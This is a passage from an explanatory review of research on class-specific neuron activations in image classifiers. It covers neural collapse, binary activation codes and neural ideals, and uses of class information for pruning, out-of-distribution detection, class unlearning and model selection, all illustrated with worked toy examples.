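μ_i · μ_j = Σ μ_i(n) μ_j(n) = 0

where the sum runs over all neurons n. ReLU activations are never negative, so no term in the sum can be negative, and the total can be zero only if every term is zero. No neuron can therefore have a positive mean for both classes. A mean of zero also implies that the neuron is off for every image of that class, since there are no negative values to cancel positive ones. It follows that each neuron is on for at most one class.

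The four-neuron layer meets this condition, but the three-neuron layer does not, because the dot product for cats and dogs is 0 + 4 + 0 = 4. Class means that are at right angles and equally long always form a simplex after centring, but the reverse is not true.

*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) proves that training can lead to this arrangement. The proof applies to a network with one hidden layer and very small initial weights, trained on inputs that are positively correlated within a class and negatively correlated between classes. Under these conditions, the class means end up at right angles, and the neurons divide into groups that each respond to one class. The activations for a class gather along a line rather than at a point, so inputs from the same class produce the same pattern at different strengths.

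For more than two classes, the proof also assumes that every neuron's starting weights already favour one class. It therefore shows that training preserves and sharpens this division, but not how it would arise from random weights. Min and colleagues also trained a network on the digits 0, 1 and 2 from MNIST, and found that its neurons and activations matched the predicted structure. Three directions described its hidden activations with an error of about 0.2%, compared with about 61% for the original images.

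### How close larger networks come

Larger networks can collapse without coming close to having each neuron respond to only one class. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (*Topological Neural Collapse*, 2026) trained fully connected ReLU networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 neurons on four data sets. All the networks collapsed by the usual geometric measures. The researchers then counted how many neurons in the last hidden layer were off for every training image of a given class.

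If each neuron were active for at most one of ten classes, at least 90% of neurons would be off for an average class. With 100 classes, at least 99% would be off.

| Data set | Off for an average class, before training | Off for an average class, after collapse | Expected if each neuron served at most one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19% | 26% | at least 90% |
| FashionMNIST | 21% | 29% | at least 90% |
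| CIFAR-10 | 14% | 24% | at least 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 56% | at least 99% |

In the three networks with ten classes, between 54% and 64% of the neurons responded to at least some images from at least nine of the ten classes. Training did make neurons more selective, especially on CIFAR-100, where all but one of the 4,096 neurons were off for some classes and on for others.

A neuron counts as on for a class if just one of several thousand images activates it slightly, so the class means could be closer to right angles than these percentages suggest. Calculating the cosines between the uncentred means would test this more directly.

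Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto also tested whether each class has its own pattern of correlations between neurons, meaning which neurons' activations rise and fall together across its images. They split each class into two random halves to check whether the pattern was reproducible. The difference between halves of the same class was 1–11% of the difference between classes before training, and 26–72% after collapse. The correlations therefore became a less reliable sign of the class, even though the class means became more reliable. This may be because activations vary so little within a class after collapse that the correlations mostly reflect small leftover fluctuations.

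### Class averages

A simpler way to describe a class's pattern is to average each neuron's activation over the images of that class. Wang and Chen (2019), in *Neurons Activation Visualization and Information Theoretic Analysis*, did this for the fully connected layers of small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR. They used softmax to convert each class's averages into shares, then calculated the entropy of those shares. Low entropy means that a few neurons dominate the pattern. In well-trained networks, the entropy fell from layer to layer, so Wang and Chen concluded that the patterns become more stable with depth.

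The entropy also depends on the size of the activations, though. Averages of 2, 1, 0 and 0 have an entropy of 1.51 bits. Doubling them to 4, 2, 0 and 0 lowers the entropy to 0.74 bits, although the relative activations are the same. Later layers might therefore have lower entropy just because their activations are larger. Low entropy doesn't show that the pattern is specific to the class either, because the same few neurons could dominate for every class.

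### On/off codes

Researchers can avoid the problem of size by writing each input's on/off pattern as a binary code, with 1 for on and 0 for off. In the toy layer, cats have the code 111, dogs have 011, and cars and ships both have 001. We can compare two classes by counting the positions where their codes differ or the number of codes they share.

Davel and colleagues could identify the class from such codes in the later layers of the ReLU networks they trained. Results were similar for a sigmoid network when they counted activations above 0.5 as on. They also followed one network through its first epoch. At first, classifying images by the on/off states worked much better than using the exact values before the ReLU, but this difference disappeared in the later layers as training continued. Batch normalisation and other sources of noise generally increased the number of different codes per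 class.

Counting the codes that two classes share can be misleading in early layers, where nearly every image has its own code. Images of cats and dogs will share few or no codes there, but the same is true of two random halves of the cat images.

### Neural ideals

Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026), in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, turn the codes of a class into algebraic rules. They collect every code that the training images of the class produce and call these the allowed codes. All other codes are forbidden. For each forbidden code, they write a polynomial that equals 1 for that code and 0 for every other code. With three neurons, for example, the polynomial for the forbidden code 101 is

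x₁(1 − x₂)x₃

where each x is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The neural ideal of the class consists of everything that one can build from these polynomials by adding them together and multiplying them by other polynomials. All of its members equal 0 for every allowed code. The ideal contains the same information as the list of allowed codes, but it can sometimes be reduced to a few short rules.

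Their small example is a network that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One hidden neuron is on if at least one input is on (OR), and the other is on only if both are (AND). The codes include the inputs as well as the hidden neurons.

| Input x₁ | Input x₂ | OR neuron x₃ | AND neuron x₄ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
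| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The allowed codes for the answer 1 are 1010 and 0110, which leaves 14 of the 16 possible codes forbidden. The 14 polynomials reduce to three rules:

x₄ = 0, 1 − x₃ = 0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ = 0

In words, the AND neuron is off, the OR neuron is on, and exactly one input is on. Yerrapati and colleagues list a fourth rule, x₁x₂ = 0, which follows from the third. The first two rules describe what the hidden neurons do, while the third concerns the inputs and so only restates the task.

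They then applied the method to an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 16 neurons and an output layer of 10. They report that images of the same digit tend to have similar codes and that no single hidden neuron determines a digit. For example, the score for 3 depends strongly on one neuron with a positive weight, but another neuron lowers the score. The finding about single neurons comes from the output weights, so it doesn't depend on the codes or the ideals. They don't report the network's accuracy, the number of codes per digit or any test on new images.

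The rules are hard to apply to a network of this size because there are so many possible codes. The 80 hidden neurons have 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, possible codes, while MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit. Almost every code is therefore forbidden only because no training image produced it. A new image of a 3 could easily break the rules for 3 even if the network classifies it correctly.

Yerrapati and colleagues present a theorem that the network assigns an input to a class exactly when the input's code satisfies all the rules for that class. This can't be true if two classes share a code, as in the toy layer, where the code 001 satisfies the rules for both cars and ships. They also present a theorem that the rules stop changing once the sample of training images is large enough. But if only one training image produces a certain code, leaving out that image changes the rules, so "large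 enough" can mean the whole training set.

### Do the patterns show more than separation?

A layer that separates the classes well will produce class-specific codes almost automatically. Suppose a layer has collapsed completely, so that every cat image produces the same activations. We could then choose any directions in activation space, set any threshold on each, and still get the same code for every cat. If the directions and thresholds are varied enough, other classes will get different codes. So finding one code per class in a late layer is not evidence that its neurons have special roles.

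A better test would be to rotate the layer at random, as Bau and colleagues did with AlexNet, and then record on/off codes along the new directions. The rotation leaves the separation between classes unchanged. For a fair comparison, researchers would set the thresholds so that the new directions are on for the same shares of images as the original neurons, and test both sets of codes on new images. If the rotated codes identify the classes just as well, the on/off patterns reflect only the separation between classes. If the original codes do better, the neuron axes matter. Davel and colleagues, Wang and Chen, and Yerrapati and colleagues did not make this comparison.

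Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto compared the correlation patterns of classes with those of random groups of images. This is a useful check on whether a pattern could arise by chance, but any layer that separates the classes would pass it.

Even if the original codes did better than the rotated ones, the network might not use them. To test that, researchers could replace each neuron's activation with its average "on" value whenever it is on, and leave it at zero otherwise. This would preserve the code but remove variation in how strongly each neuron is on. If accuracy stayed the same, the on/off pattern would be enough for the rest of the network to classify inputs equally well.

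## Can class-specific activations improve a network?

Leavitt and Morcos made one network two points more accurate by reducing class selectivity during training. Researchers have also tried to use class-specific activations in trained networks to shrink them, recognise inputs unlike the training data, remove a class, and choose between several networks. Such a method can succeed even if the class information adds nothing, so showing that the information helps requires a comparison with a method that ignores it.

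### Making a network smaller

Most methods for pruning whole neurons score every neuron, remove those with the lowest scores, and then train the remaining network a little further (fine-tuning). A class-aware method uses a score such as the neuron's mutual information with the class.

Amjad and colleagues recommend pruning by mutual information one layer at a time, because scores from different layers are not comparable. They also suggest that later layers can lose more neurons, since these layers are more redundant, and that different layers may need different scores.

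Even within a layer, scoring neurons separately can lead us to keep the wrong ones. Suppose a layer contains neuron A of the toy layer and two copies of neuron B, and we can keep only two. Using on/off information, each copy of B scores 1 bit and A scores 0.81 bits, so we would keep both copies of B. Together they carry only 1 bit, while A and one copy of B would carry 1.5 bits. *CATRO* (2021) therefore selects the channels of a layer by their joint effect on separating the classes, and reports better results than other channel-pruning methods.

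With fine-tuning, the score used to choose which filters to remove can make almost no difference. In *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning*, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) removed half of the filters from most convolutional layers of VGG-16 (each filter produces one feature map). ImageNet accuracy was 69.9% before pruning. After pruning and fine-tuning on a tenth of the training data, it was 56.9% when they removed filters at random, 59.3% when they removed those with the smallest L1 norm, and 54.9% when they removed those with the lowest entropy. With all the training data, random choice and L1 norm gave nearly the same result. They conclude that networks recover because the remaining filters adapt, rather than because the score picked the right filters to remove.

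Papers on more recent class-aware methods report strong results. *Enhanced Structured Lasso Pruning with Class-wise Information* (2025) removed 85% of the parameters of a VGG16 network for CIFAR-10 and reached an accuracy of 94.10%, slightly above the original network's. On ImageNet, it removed 55% of a ResNet's parameters and lost only 0.03 points of accuracy. It also did better than several competing methods, but pruning methods can differ in more than their use of classes. Running the same procedure with shuffled class labels would show how much the class information contributes.

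Class information can also make pruning worse. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) calculated importance separately for each class, because a neuron that detects whiskers may matter for recognising cats but few other classes. A single class could then inflate a neuron's score, and overall accuracy fell. KL selectivity has a similar weakness.

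*Class-based Quantization for Neural Networks* (2022) is about storing networks at lower numerical precision. It counts how many classes each neuron matters to. In a small VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, most neurons in layer 5 mattered to only a few classes, while layer 2 had more neurons that mattered to many. A neuron with a low count may still be necessary, because it may be the only one that supports its class.

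Language models can skip many calculations without any class information. Park, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution*, set the smallest activations in each expert to zero, choosing them separately for each token. The largest share they could remove while keeping 95% of a model's average score on five benchmarks ranged from 26.5% in the smallest of eight models to 90.8% in the largest. Skipping the corresponding calculations made the models up to 1.2 times as fast overall. This reduces computation but not memory use, because a neuron that is unnecessary for one token may be needed for the next.

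### Keeping only the neurons for a few classes

Class information should be more useful if a user needs only some of a network's classes. Mittal and colleagues tested this with 52 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A VGG-16 trained on all 1,000 classes was 74% accurate on images from these 52, while a network trained only on the 52 was 87% accurate. They pruned the 1,000-class network and fine-tuned it on the 52 classes. Their class-specific score was the average size of a filter's gradient over images of those classes.

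| Filters removed per layer | Random choice | Smallest L1 norm | Lowest class-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85.9% | 86.7% | 85.7% |
| 50% | 82.0% | 82.3% | 79.5% |
| 75% | 69.2% | 72.9% | 65.5% |

The class-specific score did worse than random choice at every level, possibly because it relies on gradients. A gradient measures the effect of a small change to the weights, and it can be close to zero even for an important filter, particularly on images the network already classifies confidently. The result therefore doesn't rule out a better way to find the filters for a few classes.

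Some evidence also suggests that the number of classes matters more than which classes they are. *Designing Energy-Efficient Convolutional Neural Networks using Energy-Aware Pruning* (2016) pruned networks for 1,000, 100 and 10 classes, and could remove more weights when there were fewer classes. After comparing ten random classes with ten dog breeds, it hypothesised that the type of class has less influence than the number. But dog breeds share many features and are harder to tell apart, so two opposite effects could have cancelled out.

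*CRISP* (2023) reports that earlier methods for pruning a network to a user's preferred classes tend to lose accuracy at high levels of pruning because they remove whole channels. It scores individual weights for those classes instead. This fits the evidence that one channel is often used for several classes, since removing such a channel also removes something the user needs.

*Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* describes a more extreme test, in which each class gets its own reduced network. For each ImageNet class, the researchers use 40 images to find the neurons that are most often influential in each layer. They then set all the others to zero and test the network on ten different images of the same class. Using new images avoids one source of bias, but a reduced network that answered "cat" for every image would still score 100% on cats. To show that the remaining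 neurons can recognise cats, researchers would also have to test the reduced network on images of other classes.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A network trained on cats, dogs, cars and ships will assign one of these classes even to a photograph of a violin. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution and try to detect it from the network's activations.

A simple class-based detector stores the mean activations for each class and flags any input that is far from all of them. In the toy layer, the activations of A, B and C are (8, 4, 1) for cats and (0, 0, 4) for ships. Suppose a new input gives (8, 0, 4). Each value is familiar by itself, because A is 8 for cats, B is 0 for cars and ships, and C is 4 for ships. But no class has this combination. The nearest class mean is that of cats, at a distance of

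√(0² + 4² + 3²) = 5

while every familiar image is at a distance of 0 from its class mean. The detector works because it uses the pattern across the layer, and it would work equally well if we rotated the layer so that no neuron was specialised. Neural collapse would gather familiar images closer to their class means, but it wouldn't guarantee that unfamiliar ones end up elsewhere.

A method called ReAct doesn't use class means. It addresses unfamiliar inputs that cause a few very strong activations and so make the network overconfident. It clips each activation a in a late layer at a fixed limit c:

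clipped activation = min(a, c)

Researchers choose c based on the activations on familiar data, for example so that 90% of those activations are below c. They then calculate the class scores from the clipped activations and flag the input if the network's confidence is low.

Suppose the cat score is half the sum of four activations. A familiar cat gives 3, 3, 2 and 2, for a score of 5. A violin gives 0, 0, 0 and 12, for a score of 6, so the network is more confident that the violin is a cat than that the cat is one. Limiting each activation to 3 leaves the cat's score at 5 but lowers the violin's to 1.5. The limit is the same for every neuron, regardless of class, and may weaken useful specialised neurons. In the toy layer, for example, a limit of 4 would halve neuron A's response to cats.

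*Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) measures which states each neuron enters on familiar data, then checks how familiar its state is on a new input. A neuron's state depends on both its output and its influence on the network's decision. Suppose we sort one neuron's states into four bins, and of 1,000 familiar images, 600 fall in the first bin, 390 in the second, 10 in the third and none in the fourth. A new image that falls in the fourth bin is suspicious, especially if it also puts many other neurons in states that familiar images rarely produce.

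Coverage of the activations alone would miss the input (8, 0, 4), because each neuron's value is familiar. Including each neuron's influence may help, since that also depends on the other neurons' activations. Liu and colleagues report that their method outperformed 21 earlier ones on benchmarks based on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. That comparison is from 2023, so it doesn't cover newer detectors. The method doesn't require class-specialised neurons, because a neuron that responds to every class can still be useful if unfamiliar inputs put it into an unusual state.

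### Removing a class

The owner of a network may have to remove a class from it, for instance because people have withdrawn permission to use their data. Training a new network without the class takes a long time, so machine unlearning methods change the existing network instead. The standard for judging these methods is comparison with a network retrained without the class.

Gong, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning*, remove a class by suppressing the filters that respond to it most selectively. For each image, they take the highest activation in a filter's feature map. The filter's score is

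D = (average for the class to be removed) − (average for all other classes)

In each layer, they select the N filters with the highest scores and multiply the weights of the kth filter by 1 − S, where

S = max(λ, 1 − k/N)

With N = 10 and λ = 0.4, the weights of the first filter shrink to 10% of their size, those of the fifth to 50%, and those of the last five to 60%.

Gong and colleagues also add a penalty during the original training that pushes the filters in each layer towards right angles to each other. They aim to make the filters overlap less, so that suppressing the filters for one class does less harm to other classes. The table shows accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after they removed one class.

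| Filters suppressed per layer | Removed class, ordinary network | Other classes, ordinary network | Removed class, with penalty | Other classes, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.4% | 92.3% | 78.7% | 93.8% |
| 3% | 76.4% | 92.2% | 16.1% | 91.9% |
| 5% | 43.3% | 89.6% | 0.0% | 90.3% |

The ordinary network still classified 43% of the class's images correctly after the 5% of filters most selective for that class were suppressed, so other filters must also support it. The method removed the class completely only in a network trained with the penalty.

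Even then, the network also used the selected filters for other classes. When the researchers repeated the experiment for all ten classes, ResNet-18's accuracy on the remaining classes fell by 4.5 points on average, from 94.3% to 89.8%. The loss ranged from 1.6 to 6.9 points, depending on the class removed. In VGG-16 the average loss was 7.7 points. Three to five epochs of fine-tuning brought ResNet-18 back to 93.3%. With λ = 1, which switches the selected filters off completely, accuracy on the other classes was only 66.5%. The researchers did not compare the selected filters with randomly chosen ones, so it is unclear how much of the effect on the removed class depends on the selection.

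The main advantage is speed. Suppressing the filters took about 0.13 seconds, compared with 73 minutes for training a new ResNet-18.

An even simpler method, logit masking, leaves the hidden neurons unchanged and prevents the network from ever choosing the class. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) included it in their comparison in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*. The table gives average results for removing single classes from a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

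| Method | Removed class | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 82.5% | 89.6% |
| New network trained without the class | 0.0% | 90.7% |
| Logit masking | 0.0% | 90.9% |
| Their method, DAMP | 0.0% | 90.3% |

Masking raised accuracy on the other classes because the network could no longer, for example, mistake a dog for a cat. Accuracy alone is no reason to change the hidden neurons, but masking leaves all the information about the class inside the network, where a new output layer could use it. Hatami and colleagues found that several other methods also relied partly on lowering the class's bias in the output layer.

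DAMP removes a direction instead of selecting neurons. In each layer, it takes the mean activations for the unwanted class and subtracts whatever a weighted sum of the other class means can reproduce. It scales the remainder to length 1, which gives a direction q, and changes the next layer's weights W to

W′ = W(I − α q qᵀ)

With α = 1, the next layer no longer receives anything along q. DAMP uses smaller values of α in early layers and in layers where a probe can't easily separate the unwanted class from the rest.

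The toy layer shows when this differs from removing a neuron. To remove cats, we start with their means, (8, 4, 1). Weighted sums of the means for dogs, cars and ships can produce any values on B and C, but are always 0 on A. The remainder is therefore (8, 0, 0), so q is neuron A. When we remove dogs instead, the remainder points along 2B − A, which is 8 for dogs and 0 for every other class. No single neuron responds only to dogs, since B also responds to cats. A specialised neuron therefore makes a class easier to remove, but the method also works without one.

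DAMP can also reduce accuracy on the classes it is meant to keep. When Hatami and colleagues removed 5% of the Tiny ImageNet classes from the small convolutional network, accuracy on the rest fell from 54.8% to 34.7%. In ResNet-18, it fell only from 53.3% to 52.1%. They also acknowledge that a mean may describe a class poorly if its images vary widely.

They judge removal by how closely the activations resemble those of a network trained without the class. This is a fairer target than making the class impossible to decode. A network trained without cats may still produce similar activations for different cats, because features it learned from dogs can also distinguish cats from cars.

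Image generators have a similar problem with neurons that serve several purposes. *Forget-It-All* (2026) tried to make such a model forget several concepts at once by masking neurons linked to them. Masking all these neurons removed the concepts but made the images poor. Image quality improved markedly when the method spared a small share of neurons that were active regardless of the concept. In language models, masking neurons only within a concept's activation range can reduce the damage to other concepts, though it doesn't prevent it.

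### Repairing mistakes

Removing neurons sometimes corrects a network's errors. Amjad and colleagues cite two studies in which ablating neurons specific to one class improved recognition of an unrelated class. Kawamura and colleagues saw a similar gain in their audio network. A researcher could search for such neurons, but would have to confirm the gain on new data, because some ablations will seem to help by chance.

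Suppressing a neuron that detects a misleading cue can also make predictions worse. In Hesse and colleagues' skin-lesion network, for example, a missing colourful patch counted as evidence of malignancy. If we found a neuron that detects the patch and set it to zero, the rest of the network would process every image as if the patch were missing, which could push benign lesions towards "malignant". Fixing the neuron at an intermediate value might avoid this bias, but other neurons could still carry the same cue.

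### Choosing a model without a test set

Developers usually train several versions of a network and keep the one that does best on images they held back from training. Morcos and colleagues tested whether their random-order ablation curves, which need only training images, could replace these held-back images. They summarised each curve by the area under it. For example:

| Neurons ablated | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
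|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network P | 100% | 100% | 90% | 60% | 10% | 0.76 |
| Network Q | 100% | 70% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 0.41 |

Both networks classify every training image correctly, but P withstands ablation better, so we would expect it to do better on new images.

Morcos and colleagues trained 192 networks on CIFAR-10, two for each of 96 combinations of training settings. The rank correlation between the area and test accuracy was 0.914. They then repeatedly drew 48 settings at random and chose the one with the largest area. Its test accuracy was the highest of the 48 in 13% of cases, among the top five in 83% and among the top ten in 98%. Choosing at random would give about 2%, 10% and 21%. On average, the chosen network's test accuracy was 1 point below the best.

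The area might also show when to stop training. In a network trained on MNIST, it began to fall at the point where the errors on training and test images started to diverge. Morcos and colleagues caution that these results may not hold on more complicated data sets. Comparing the area with training accuracy would also be useful, because the curve starts at that accuracy. A poorly trained network could therefore have both a small area and low test accuracy, however much it relies on single neurons.

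Later work has used the same idea in different forms. *AL2* (2020), which penalises activations during training, found that the area under the ablation curve agreed with its other measures of generalisation. But in one comparison, the network trained with the penalty had a larger area than the one trained without it, even though both performed similarly on the task. The penalty acts on the layer that the researchers ablated, so it may have changed how that layer responds to ablation without changing how well the network generalises.

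In *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) remove weights instead of neurons. They define a network's prunability as the smallest fraction of weights it can keep without its training loss rising by more than 10%. They normally remove the smallest weights first and don't retrain the network. A lower fraction predicts better performance on new images.

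Using a fraction matters when networks differ in size. Suppose a network with 1 million weights can be pruned to 200,000, and one with 4 million can be pruned to 400,000. The number of remaining weights would predict that the smaller network generalises better, while the fraction (20% against 10%) would predict that the larger one does. Kuhn and colleagues found that larger networks did tend to generalise better. Across many convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, prunability predicted generalisation better than similar measures based on random changes to the weights. These results support the link between robustness to damage and generalisation, but they do not directly test the ablation curve.

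Neither method uses specialised neurons, since one ablates neurons at random and the other ranks weights by size. *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity* (2021) comes closer. It ranks neurons in a late layer by how active they are for a chosen set of images, then ablates them cumulatively from each end of the ranking. If the network depends on a few highly active neurons, the two accuracy curves will be far apart. Ablating in random order would hide this difference.
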